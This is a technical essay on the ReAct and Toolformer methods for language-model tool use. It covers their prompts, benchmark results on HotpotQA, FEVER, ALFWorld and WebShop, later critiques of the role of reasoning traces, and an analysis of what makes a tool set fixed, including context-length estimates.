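- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the "find" function in a browser.
- `finish[answer]` gives the answer and ends the task.

This search is much weaker than the search engines available at the time. Yao and colleagues wanted to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to force the model to work out what to look for. In the prompts printed in the paper, only the exemplars show which actions exist. The published code precedes the exemplars with an instruction that lists the three actions.

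One exemplar asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. Its five steps are shortened below.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the area first, then its elevation | `Search[Colorado orogeny]` | A general description of the orogeny |
| 2 | This doesn't mention the eastern sector | `Lookup[eastern sector]` | The sector extends into the High Plains |
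| 3 | The elevation of the High Plains is needed | `Search[High Plains]` | The name can mean either of two regions |
| 4 | It must be the one in the United States | `Search[High Plains (United States)]` | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | This answers the question | `Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | |

A person wrote the thoughts and chose the actions in this example. On a new question, the model writes both, and the harness has to interrupt generation after every action to insert the observation, as it does at Toolformer's arrow. Each search in the example after the first depends on what the previous one returned, and step 4 recovers from a failed search.

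Yao and colleagues made the comparison prompts by removing parts of the ReAct example solutions. Removing the thoughts gives an "Act" prompt, removing the actions and observations gives a chain-of-thought prompt, and keeping only the questions and answers gives a standard prompt. All the prompts therefore use the same example questions.

### Results on questions and claims

Answers to HotpotQA count as correct only if they match the reference answer exactly. All the figures are percentages for PaLM.

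| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency (21 chains of thought) | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored slightly below chain of thought and even below standard prompting, which used neither reasoning nor Wikipedia. On FEVER, it beat chain of thought by 4.6 points. Yao and colleagues note that a true claim and a false one may differ only in a small detail, so looking things up matters more there. Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by about 2 points on both benchmarks. Systems trained specifically for these tasks scored far higher, with 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER.

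To find out what went wrong on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 100 solutions from each of the two methods, 50 with correct answers and 50 with incorrect ones.

| | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | | |
| Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| **Incorrect answers** | | |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
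| Invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, but not an exact match | 29% | 28% |

Access to Wikipedia nearly eliminated invented facts, which were the main problem with chain of thought. None of ReAct's incorrect answers involved made-up facts, although 6% of its correct ones still did. However, ReAct made far more reasoning errors than chain of thought. The model often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspect that this happened because the software always picked the most probable token, and they think that alternating between thoughts and actions also made the reasoning less flexible. Some searches also returned nothing useful, partly because the search tool they had chosen was weak.

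Since the two methods failed in different ways, Yao and colleagues combined them. They used self-consistency, a version of chain of thought in which the model answers the question many times with some randomness and the most common answer is used. One combination starts with ReAct and switches to self-consistency if ReAct has no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. The other starts with self-consistency and switches to ReAct if the most common answer gets less than half the votes, which suggests that the model doesn't know the answer. These combinations gave the best results in the table, and with three to five votes they matched self-consistency with 21. A fixed rule in the software decides when to switch, although Yao and colleagues describe the model as deciding.

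Some of the reference answers were out of date. One question was about the size of a hotel that had grown since the answer was written. ReAct found the current figure. Standard prompting and chain of thought made up wrong ones, and Act failed even though it had the same access to the web as ReAct.

### Household tasks and online shopping

Thoughts helped more in tasks with many actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with six types of task, such as heating an object or examining it under a lamp. A house can have more than 50 locations, and even an expert may need more than 50 steps to finish a task. The exemplars for this game contain only occasional thoughts, and the model decides when to write one. The thoughts serve to break down the goal, track progress, choose the next subgoal and suggest where an object might be.

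For each type of task, Yao and colleagues wrote three solutions and built six prompts, one for each ordered pair of solutions. They ran all six on 134 new games. ReAct completed 71% of the games with its best prompt, 57% on average and 48% with its worst. Act, which used the same solutions without the thoughts, completed 45% with its best prompt. BUTLER, an earlier system trained on 100,000 expert solutions for each type of task, completed 37% in its best run. Act often lost track of what it had already done, and in one game it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one.

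The kind of thought also affected performance. Inner Monologue, an earlier method for robots, gave the model running descriptions of its surroundings and of what remained to be done. When Yao and colleagues imitated it by limiting thoughts to the current goal and subgoal, the best result fell to 53%. The model's thoughts no longer covered when a subgoal was complete, what should come next or where an object was likely to be.

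WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the model must find and buy an item that fits a description, such as a nightstand with drawers, a nickel finish and a price below $140. With one example in its prompt, ReAct bought a fully suitable product for 40.0% of 500 requests, compared with 30.1% for Act. A system trained on 1,012 human demonstrations reached 29.1%, and further reinforcement learning didn't improve it. Human experts reached 59.6%, partly because they looked at many more products and rephrased their searches more often.

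ReAct also worked with a version of GPT-3, which scored 78.4% on ALFWorld with the prompts that had worked best for PaLM. Yao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's training to follow instructions may have helped. They also showed, in a single example, that a person could correct the model by editing its thoughts. After they deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, the model completed a game it had previously failed. Editing two thoughts is easier than typing in dozens of actions by hand.

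### Fine-tuning on 3,000 solutions

Small models could not learn the method from a prompt. When Yao and colleagues tested the four basic methods on HotpotQA with the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct came last. They think learning both to reason and to act from a few examples was too hard for these models.

Fine-tuning reversed the order, making ReAct the best of the four methods. Yao and colleagues took 3,000 ReAct solutions that had led to correct answers and trained the smaller models to write the entire sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. They made similar training sets for the other methods. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ReAct solutions beat every prompting method with the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method with the 540-billion-parameter model.

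Standard prompting and chain of thought gained much less from fine-tuning. According to Yao and colleagues, training on solutions from these two methods mostly teaches a model to memorise facts, some of which may be false, whereas ReAct and Act solutions teach it how to look facts up. Consistent with this explanation, ReAct and Act generally kept improving with more training steps, up to the 4,000 used, while the other two soon got worse.

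This experiment received less attention than the prompts, but it is closer to how developers now build agents. Yao and colleagues kept successful attempts and used them for training, as in TALM's self-training a few months earlier. They expected more human-written solutions, training on many tasks and reinforcement learning to improve the method further.

### Do the thoughts explain the success?

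The main criticism of ReAct concerns its exemplars. For each ALFWorld game, Yao and colleagues gave the model two exemplars that solved the same type of task. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested whether the results came from the thoughts or from the similarity between the exemplars and the task. They ran three groups of experiments, keeping the original code and changing only the exemplars.

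In the first group of prompt versions, Verma and colleagues collected the thoughts into a single thought at the beginning instead of spreading them through the solution. In a second version of that thought, they replaced the names of objects and places with general words.

In the second group, they changed what the thoughts said. A placebo version gave advice that contained no information about the task, such as to take a deep breath and work step by step. Another replaced the helpful guidance with two actions that failed, and a third added explanations of the failures. They also reversed the order of the sentences within each thought.

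The third group made the exemplars less similar to the test task. Verma and colleagues replaced 36 names with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", or used one or two exemplars from a different type of task. Other versions changed the object's destination and added pointless repeated actions, showed only the shortest possible solution, or gave one exemplar for each of the six task types.

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) extends the first version with more models, the WebShop task and the Act comparison. These are some of its results on ALFWorld, as percentages of games completed.

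| Exemplars | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts (Act) | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| One thought at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Both from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

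Bhambri and colleagues conclude that neither the position nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance. They think the models were retrieving and adapting the solutions in the prompt, and so succeeded when an example closely resembled the task. If so, the prompt writer has to supply a suitable example for every type of problem.

Every model's score fell to single digits when the prompt contained two exemplars from another type of task. With one exemplar of each type, including the type being tested, scores stayed close to the original results.

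But part of the drop may simply be due to missing or incorrect information about the game's commands. The original ALFWorld prompt does not list the commands, so the exemplars are also the only documentation of the tools. In the test with other types of task, the model received exemplars of putting an object somewhere when it had to heat one, and such exemplars need not include the command for heating. In the synonym test, the game still used the old names, so a model that copied "cupboard" from an exemplar would have produced an invalid command.

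Two other experiments are harder to explain this way. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate at putting two objects somewhere fell from 52% to 9% when its exemplars showed the task with only one object, although the commands are the same. Its success rate at putting one object somewhere fell from 18% to zero when the exemplars showed heating an object, even though the heating task includes that step.

The evidence against thoughts is weaker. GPT-4 did far better without them, but Claude 3 Opus did worse, and it dropped from 56.6% to 30.0% with placebo thoughts, so it seems to have used their content. Bhambri and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude on only 60 games each, so a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction. Claude's smaller changes could therefore be chance, but the drop to 30.0% probably isn't. The version with a single thought at the start still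 includes reasoning, because that thought gives the model a plan. Its results show that in this game a plan at the start can work as well as thoughts along the way.

Another problem is that all four models' baseline scores were well below the 71% and 78% that Yao and colleagues reported with PaLM and GPT-3. GPT-4o, a newer model, scored zero in every version, including Act, because it added explanations to its commands and the harness could not parse them. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that a more tolerant harness might have solved this, but they wanted to treat all models alike. Some of their results may therefore reflect how well a model kept to the format.

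On WebShop, success rates were between 1% and 8% in every condition, far below the original 40%. Bhambri and colleagues suggest this was because their randomly chosen requests were less similar to the exemplar. With rates this low, we can learn little from comparing the conditions. For example, GPT-4's 4% with ReAct and 8% with Act are two and four successes out of 50.

### Later tests with and without thoughts

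Two later studies compared ReAct with acting alone in harnesses that newer models could operate. In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) cited the criticism and tried to improve the thoughts. They also tested having the model write one plan at the start and then only actions. In *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) used more recent models. The table shows ALFWorld success rates in percent.

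| Study | Model | No thoughts | One plan at the start | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 43.3 | 59.0 | 53.0 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 21.6 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 69.4 | – | 81.3 |
| | GPT-4o | 67.2 | – | 85.1 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.6 | – | 84.3 |

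Thoughts helped all the models in both studies, including GPT-4o, which had scored zero in the earlier study. Liu and colleagues found the same on two other benchmarks. In AppWorld, where a model writes code to operate simulated apps such as a payment service, thoughts raised GPT-4o's success rate on the standard tasks from 17.9% to 48.8%. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate rose only from 14.3% to 17.3%.

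The results support one part of the criticism. In ALFWorld, a single plan at the start worked as well as thoughts throughout, and sometimes better. But on ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments, the smaller Llama model completed 14.7% of the tasks with a plan at the start and 27.5% with ReAct. Kim and colleagues attribute this to weaker models having trouble remembering and following their plan.

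Kim and colleagues also measured how strongly a thought influences the next action. They calculated the entropy of the model's choice, which is high when many actions are about equally probable and zero when one is certain:

$$H = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid c) \log \pi(a \mid c)$$

For the smaller Llama model, the average over 134 games fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with them. If the logarithm is natural, this is like choosing between 1.35 equally likely actions instead of 3.4. In a game that involved heating an apple, Kim and colleagues gave the model different thoughts at the same point. A relevant thought made appropriate actions more probable, and a false one did the same for inappropriate actions.

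The model failed some games only when it wrote thoughts. In one, the agent was looking for a bar of soap and had already found that a cabinet contained only a bottle of soap. Its next thought led it back to the same cabinet, and it got stuck in a loop like those Yao and colleagues found on HotpotQA. Kim and colleagues blame the focus on the next action, which lets the model lose track of its situation and goal. Their alternative has the model reflect on how its current state relates to the task before it acts. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on ALFWorld to 93.3% and more than doubled that of the smaller Llama model, to 60.5%. When the smaller model only stated its situation or its goal, without relating the two, it did worse than with ReAct.

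Liu and colleagues went further and moved part of the planning into software. Their harness keeps a stack of goals with the original task at the bottom, and the model acts on the goal at the top. At certain points, such as after a failure, the harness makes an extra call to the model to check whether the top goal still serves the task and is currently possible. If something it needs is missing, the harness adds a new goal on top, and if the goal is wrong, the harness returns to the one below.

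In one AppWorld task, the model had to settle a shared dinner bill through a payment app. Plain ReAct kept sending requests without logging in until it ran out of steps. With the goal stack, the model responded to the first error by adding a goal to log in, and it completed the task. On AppWorld's harder tasks, the goal stack raised the Qwen model's success rate from 8.6% to 30.7%, but used about twice as many tokens per task. DeepSeek-V3.2, which started out much better, improved only from 56.1% to 60.0%.

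Neither study reports testing exemplars from another type of task. The criticism's strongest finding, that ReAct's success depended on closely matching exemplars, therefore still stands for the models Bhambri and colleagues tested. The broader claim that the content of thoughts hardly matters does not fit the later results.

### From exemplars to trained behaviour

Many recent ReAct prompts have no exemplars. The typical prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three tools in one line each, instructs the model to alternate between thoughts and actions, and specifies the format. The ALFWorld agent in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) gets similar instructions, and its harness also lists the available actions after every observation. The model no longer has to infer the game's commands from solutions to similar tasks, which was one weakness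 of the original prompt.

Such instructions work because models have become better at following them and at reasoning without a demonstration. *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2* (2025), a survey of systems that combine reasoning with search, distinguishes three approaches. ReAct usually relies on examples that show the cycle of thought, action and observation. In function calling, the model writes a structured call to a tool, often without writing out its reasoning first. The third approach, which the survey describes as a growing trend, uses models that are already strong at reasoning.

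OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and the ReTool model learned to alternate between reasoning and tool calls through reinforcement learning. This training can reward reasoning that identifies an error and leads to a corrected call, so nobody has to write an example of it. Yao and colleagues could train only on solutions that a prompted model had already produced, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps making new attempts as it improves.

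The loop is the same as in the Colorado example. Training can teach a model when to stop and reason and how to respond to a bad result, but the model still needs a description in its context of any tool it first encounters after training.

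## What exactly was fixed: four conditions and some hard cases

ReAct introduced its tools through examples in the prompt, and Toolformer learned its tools in training. In both cases, researchers picked the tools in advance, and the model could not get another one while it worked. The phrase "fixed tool set" combines several assumptions that a system can drop one at a time.

### The four conditions

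1. The designer chooses the tools before the task begins.
2. The model knows all of them, from its context or from its weights.
3. The set stays the same during the task.
4. The designer already knows that the tools suit the task.

Conditions 1 to 3 make a tool set fixed. Condition 4 is an extra assumption about how well the set matches the work.

To separate conditions 2 and 3, let $T_t$ be the tools that the harness will run at step $t$, and $K_t$ the tools that the model has been trained or prompted to use by that step. Condition 2 requires $K_t = T_t$, and condition 3 requires $T_{t+1} = T_t$. The model will hardly ever call a tool outside $K_t$, even if the harness could run it. If $K_t$ includes a tool that the harness can't run, the model's calls to it will fail.

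A system can meet some of these conditions and not others, as a few invented examples show. A company might connect 1,000 tools to its assistant but show the model only the ten that seem to match a request, which breaks condition 2. A shop's assistant might get a refund tool only after the customer logs in, which breaks condition 3. A general assistant might offer everyone the same 20 tools with no guarantee that any of them will help with a particular question, which breaks condition 4 even though the tool set is fixed.

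### Testing the two methods

On the Wikipedia tasks, ReAct meets all four conditions. Yao and colleagues designed the `search` and `lookup` tools themselves. (The third action, `finish`, is hardly a tool, because it returns nothing the model can use.) The exemplars show both tools, although the three for FEVER contain only one `lookup`, and nothing else in the printed prompt indicates that the tool exists. The set stayed the same throughout each task, and it suited both benchmarks, whose questions and claims rest on facts from Wikipedia.

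Toolformer meets the first three conditions. Schick and colleagues chose the five tools before training, and the model's knowledge of them is stored in its weights. There was little chance for the set to change during a task, since the model could make only one call per input.

The methods differ on condition 4. For statements with a missing fact, Toolformer's whole instruction was "Please complete the following text so that it is factually correct", followed by the statement. For word problems, the prompt was the problem followed by "The answer is". Neither prompt suggested a tool, so the model had to pick one or answer without one. But Schick and colleagues chose benchmarks for which they assumed at least one of the tools would be useful. Their experiments therefore tested whether the model could find the right tool in a set that probably contained one, but not what happens when no tool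 fits.

| Condition | ReAct | Toolformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Designer chooses the tools before the task | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Model knows all of them | Yes, from exemplars in the prompt | Yes, from its weights |
| 3. Set stays the same during the task | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Designer knows that the tools suit the task | Yes, with separate exemplars for each benchmark | No, although the benchmarks favored the tools |

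Researchers still build systems like this when it suits their purpose. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) tests whether models can follow long official manuals, and its ReAct agent gets a separate set of tools for each subject, with eight for the manual of American diagnosis codes and seven for federal sentencing rules. The tools are deliberately narrow. One lists possible headings in an index, and another opens a single diagnosis code. Tools that did more would make the test easier, because the model has to work out which part of the manual to consult next.

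### In the prompt or in the weights

No prompt ever contained Toolformer's full tool set, either in training or in use, although people sometimes describe both methods as putting a tool set into the prompt. Schick and colleagues wrote prompts about tools only to have GPT-J annotate the training texts, and each prompt covered one of the five tools, such as the calculator or the calendar. They combined the tools only when they merged the annotated texts for fine-tuning.

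The description is right for ReAct, but it can mislead readers about the prompt. The printed FEVER prompt begins with a one-sentence instruction to determine whether an observation supports or refutes a claim. The instruction doesn't name the tools or explain what they do.

Recent papers vary in how well they describe this. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) correctly explains in a few lines that ReAct works "through carefully designed prompts", while Toolformer keeps calls according to how they change the model's prediction loss. *Meta-Tool* (2026) also distinguishes between learning from the context and fine-tuning, and calls the resulting systems "static snapshots of a tool ecosystem", which is a fair summary of conditions 1 and 3. Its description of the fine-tuning as extensive is less accurate, because Toolformer's was fairly small.

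*ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) correctly describes Toolformer as fine-tuned, but it says that ReAct gives the model its tools as "structured definitions (often JSON)" in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. (JSON is a common text format for structured data.) ReAct's original prompts contained no such definitions.

The mistake is understandable, because the name "ReAct" now often refers to a newer kind of prompt. The "ReAct format" in *ToolSelf* (2026) tells the model to solve the user's question by calling one or more of the following tools. This is followed by a slot marked "[Tool definitions inserted here]" and instructions to alternate between thinking and tool calls. The prompt keeps Yao and colleagues' loop, but a developer can fill the slot with other tools without writing a new exemplar.

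### Adding a tool

Suppose a developer wants to add a unit converter to each of the original systems. For both, somebody has to write the converter and connect it to the harness. This adds it to $T$. Adding it to $K$, so that the model knows about it, takes a different kind of work in each system.

To add a tool to ReAct, the developer writes at least one new exemplar. The developer could change the Colorado question to request the height of the High Plains in meters. After the step that finds the figure of 7,000 feet, the exemplar would include a thought that the answer must be in meters, the action `convert[7,000 ft to m]` and the observation "2,134 m". The model can use the tool from the next request on, but the exemplar helps only with questions like those in HotpotQA. FEVER and the online shop have separate prompts, and each would need its own exemplar. Every exemplar also takes up room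 in the context, and Yao and colleagues warn that complex tasks with large action spaces need more of them than the context can easily hold.

For Toolformer, the developer has to go through most of the training procedure again:

1. Write a prompt with a few examples of sentences in which a call to the converter would help.
2. Find web pages where such calls are likely to be useful, perhaps those that give the same measurement in two units.
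3. Have GPT-J annotate these pages, and run every call it writes.
4. Choose a threshold for the loss filter and discard the calls that fall below it.
5. Merge the remaining texts with those for the other tools and fine-tune the model.

Steps 2 and 4 take some judgment. For the translator, Schick and colleagues used a language-identification program to find non-English passages with English text before and after them. Only 994 texts with calculator calls would have passed the filter at its default threshold. The developer could probably reuse the texts for the five old tools, since GPT-J annotated texts for each tool separately. After this work, the model could use the converter in any kind of text, without an example in the context.

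This problem still arises with models trained to use tools. *ToolAnchor* (2026) starts with an agent already trained to use web search, a browser, a Python interpreter, a search engine for academic papers and a file reader. It then studies how to add image tools, such as one that describes a picture and one that searches for part of it. The agent follows ReAct's loop of thought, action and observation, but its habits come from training, which makes it closer to Toolformer in that respect.

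### Removing or replacing a tool

Removing a tool is much easier, because the developer can take it out of $T$ without changing $K$. Schick and colleagues did this whenever they blocked one or all of Toolformer's tools for a test. They didn't have to retrain the model, and its weights still contained everything it had learned about the tools.

With ReAct, the developer should also change the exemplars, or the model will keep imitating calls that no longer work. This only requires deleting text, as Yao and colleagues did to make their comparison prompts.

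An early version of LangChain, a software library for building applications with language models, shows how closely the original ReAct prompt was tied to its tools. LangChain's ReAct agent for searching documents raised an error unless the developer supplied exactly two tools, named "Search" and "Lookup". The function that created the prompt ignored the list of tools it received, including their short descriptions, and always returned the same ready-made Wikipedia prompt.

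The restriction was sensible given that prompt. The model would have had no information about a third tool, and if "Lookup" had been missing, the model would probably still have generated calls to it. The error message was a crude way to enforce $K = T$.

Replacing the program behind a tool can be even easier. While annotating the training texts, Schick and colleagues used a smaller version of Atlas, the question-answering model, because they had to process millions of calls. They switched to a larger version for the tests. Toolformer needed no further training because the tool's name and input format stayed the same. Training had fixed in its weights how to call each tool and when a call tends to help, but not which program produces the answer.

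### Household commands and shop buttons

It is harder to tell what counts as one tool in ALFWorld, the simulated household, than in the earlier cases. One kitchen in the printed prompts has 29 places to go, from "cabinet 1" to "toaster 1". When the agent reaches the dining table, it finds 16 objects it could take. If every complete command were a separate tool, the set would change at almost every step, and nobody could have listed it in advance.

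It makes more sense to count each verb as a tool. "Take" is then one tool whose input is an object and a place, just as a calculator is one tool for any sum. Counted this way, the game has a handful of tools, and the set stays the same. A command can still fail when the tool's conditions for use are not met. In one game, the agent tried to clean a knife before going to the sink, and the game returned "Nothing happens," although "clean" was still in the set. Similarly, `lookup` stays in the set but needs a page to look in.

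ALFWorld falls slightly short of condition 2. The printed exemplar for cleaning tasks shows how to go somewhere and how to open, take, clean and put things, but not how to switch on a lamp, although the game has a command for that. So $K$ was smaller than $T$, unless the model could guess the missing commands. This gap did little harm because condition 4 made up for it. Yao and colleagues knew the type of each task and chose exemplars to match. Bhambri and colleagues removed this protection by using exemplars from a different type of task.

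WebShop, the simulated shop, is a harder case. The model writes only two kinds of command that affect the shop, `search` and `click`, but what it can click changes with the page. In the printed exemplar, a list of deodorants has buttons for individual products and for the next page. The page for one deodorant has buttons for five scents, three sizes, "Description", "Reviews" and "Buy Now". The model learns about these buttons from the observation, after the task has started.

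If each command counts as a tool, the set is fixed at two. Yao and colleagues list four actions: searching, choosing a product, choosing options and buying. That set is also fixed, although the model can buy something only from a product page. The set changes during the task only if each button counts as a tool.

Counting names is not quite enough to tell whether a tool set is fixed, since a designer could put any number of tools behind one name. LangChain's version of the ReAct agent for text games did something similar by accepting a single tool called "Play". It also matters whether the designer knew in advance what the calls could do. WebShop meets this condition because its pages differ in their products and options, but the buttons do the same few things everywhere. An agent that can click anything on the open web does not meet it, because it may come across a button that transfers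 money or deletes an account, which is effectively a new ability.

### Search engines and Python interpreters

A search engine is one tool, however much content it can return. Toolformer searched a stored copy of Wikipedia and ReAct searched the live site, but a change in the content would not have changed either tool set. If a search returned a page describing another program, the model would have the description in its context, but the harness still couldn't run the program.

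The case is different if the search returns tools that the harness will run. The agent in *DeepAgent* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) can search for tools as one of its actions, so the model starts without knowing all of them and condition 2 fails.

A Python interpreter is one tool with practically unlimited behavior. Like Toolformer's calculator, it takes text and returns text, but it accepts any program. A model with an interpreter wouldn't need a unit converter to be added, because it could convert 7,000 feet to meters by multiplying by 0.3048 in a line of code.

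A system whose only tool is an interpreter still has a fixed tool set under the first three conditions, because they describe how the model gets its tools, not how much it can do with them. Li, Jiao and colleagues classify recent agents in the same way, describing search, browsing and coding as a "small, fixed tool set" that limits how general the agents are. "Small" is a little misleading, since code can replace many specialized tools, but it can't replace those that depend on access to someone else's system, such as a tool for changing a hotel booking.

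The tool set stops being fixed once the system saves the model's code under a name and offers it as a tool in later steps. *Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with no tools and builds a library of functions this way. It places ReAct and Toolformer in the contrasting "static tool paradigm".

### Closed, open and dynamic tool sets

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents based on language models, classifies methods of tool use by whether their tool set is closed, open or dynamic. A closed tool set is fixed and known at training. An open one can be extended to tools the model has not seen. In a dynamic one, the available tools change from task to task. The survey's table lists Toolformer as closed, which agrees with Toolformer's results under the first three conditions.

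ReAct is missing from the table and would be difficult to place. Its `search` and `lookup` tools were not known at training, because PaLM was already finished when Yao and colleagues wrote the exemplars, so in that sense the set was open. The tools also changed from one benchmark to the next, from Wikipedia to household commands to shop buttons, which resembles the dynamic class. But within any one task, ReAct's tools were as fixed as Toolformer's.

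The difficulty is that the survey's classes and the four conditions cover different periods. The classes compare the tools available in training with those available later, or one task with another, while conditions 2 and 3 concern a single task. A system that receives a new list of tools with every request is dynamic in the survey's sense, but it can still meet both conditions if the model sees the whole list at the start and the list doesn't change during the task.

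Qi and colleagues also write that all the methods in their chapter on single agents, which includes ReAct, assume "known tool sets". This claim fits poorly with their table, where most of the methods are open or dynamic. The claim is accurate for ReAct and Toolformer, but not for a method like AnyTool, which the same chapter describes as selecting tools from a large collection over several rounds.

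## Why the early systems fixed their tools

Remarks in the ReAct and Toolformer papers, and the state of models and tools in 2022, suggest five reasons for fixing the tool set, though neither paper argues for a fixed set as such. Models needed demonstrations of tool use, demonstrations took up context, experiments needed a constant set-up, no catalogue of tools for models existed, and a short list of tools was easy to check. Some of these reasons explain ReAct's fixed set much better than Toolformer's.

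### Models that needed demonstrations

A model trained only on ordinary text rarely writes tool calls in the right format. If a written description of the tools doesn't fix this, someone has to write examples before the task starts, which requires knowing the tools in advance.

Schick and colleagues nearly state this reason, since one of their two requirements for a tool was that they could obtain a few demonstrations of its use. For ReAct, this reason is an inference, because Yao and colleagues never claim that a description would have failed. Their published code lists the three Wikipedia actions in an instruction, but always with exemplars, and they report no test of the instruction alone.

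Evidence from the following year mostly supports it. *API-Bank* (2023) is a benchmark that tests whether models can call tools correctly. The original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got very few calls right, while two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters got about 20% right, so size was evidently not the obstacle. *API-Bank* tentatively attributes GPT-3's result to its lack of instruction tuning, which is training on instructions paired with good responses. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove this. But fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on the benchmark's training data raised its score by 26 points, to nearly the level of GPT-3.5, so the right kind of training clearly helped.

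The PaLM and GPT-J models behind ReAct and Toolformer were not instruction-tuned. ReAct also tested an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 with the same prompts, and it scored 30.8% on a sample of 500 HotpotQA questions, compared with 29.4% for PaLM. A model that might have used tools from descriptions alone was therefore already available in 2022.

By August 2023, some models could use tools from descriptions alone. *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (2023) compares prompts with only documentation to prompts with demonstrations. On existing benchmarks, the two did about equally well. On a new set of tasks with hundreds of available tools, documentation without demonstrations did significantly better than demonstrations without documentation, as one would expect, because a handful of demonstrations can't cover hundreds of tools. A badly chosen demonstration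 can also bias how a model uses a tool, according to the paper. This fits the later finding by Bhambri and colleagues that ReAct's success depended on closely matching examples.

In another test, the models received documentation for image and video programs too new for examples of their use to have been in the training data. The models combined these programs to reproduce the functions of two other new programs, again without demonstrations. This was ten months after ReAct. Developers have since trained models directly on tool definitions, and demonstrations have become optional for most tools.

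### Room in the context

Demonstrations also take up space in the prompt. Yao and colleagues warned that demonstrations for large action spaces could exceed the input limit. They didn't say how many tools would have fitted, but we can make a rough estimate.

PaLM, GPT-J and the original GPT-3 each had a context limit of 2,048 tokens. *Large Language Models are legal but they are not* (2023) gives this figure for PaLM, the model card *GPT-J 6B* for GPT-J, and *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) for GPT-3.

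The six HotpotQA exemplars come to about 5,800 characters. At four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is 1,450 tokens, or about 240 per exemplar. This leaves about 600 tokens for the new question, the model's thoughts and the search results. If $C$ is the context length, $R$ the space reserved for the new task, $e$ the length of an exemplar and $d$ the number of exemplars that each tool needs, the number of tools is roughly

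$$N \approx \frac{1}{d}\left\lfloor \frac{C - R}{e} \right\rfloor.$$

The formula assumes that each exemplar introduces one tool. In the HotpotQA prompt, `search` appears in all six exemplars and `lookup` in two, so $d = 2$ seems a reasonable minimum. The table keeps $R$ at 600 and $e$ at 240. The context lengths for the later models also come from *The Cognitive Divergence*.

| Model | Context length in tokens | Exemplars that fit | Tools, with two exemplars each |
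|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, GPT-3 and GPT-J | 2,048 | 6 | 3 |
| ChatGPT at its launch, November 2022 | 4,096 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 128,000 | 530 | 265 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | 1,000,000 | 4,164 | 2,082 |

If each exemplar introduced two tools and one demonstration of each were enough, PaLM's context would have held examples for 12 tools, so the likely range is 3 to 12. A reserve of 600 tokens is small, since a search can return five full sentences, but few questions needed many steps. Only 0.84% of ReAct's correct HotpotQA answers took all seven steps.

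This limit doesn't explain the choice of tools on the Wikipedia tasks, though. The three FEVER exemplars use only about 800 tokens, less than half of PaLM's context, and Yao and colleagues found that more exemplars did not improve performance, so they had unused room for another tool or two.

The limit mattered more in ALFWorld, the household game. By the same rough count, the printed solution to a cleaning task takes about 500 tokens, partly because the game lists every object the agent can see. Two such solutions fill half of PaLM's context, and the new game has to fit in the other half. One solution for each of the six types of task would take around 3,000 tokens, more than the whole context. This may be one reason each prompt covered a single type of task, although Yao and colleagues were also following the game's creators, who had tested the types separately.

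Context length hardly limited the number of tools Toolformer could use. Each tool had its own annotation prompt, so adding to its five tools would not have made any prompt longer. The main limit was training data, since useful calculator calls were already scarce and a filter threshold of 2.0 would have left only 138 texts with any. A developer with dozens of specialized tools would probably find that many of them, like the calculator, had useful calls in very few web pages.

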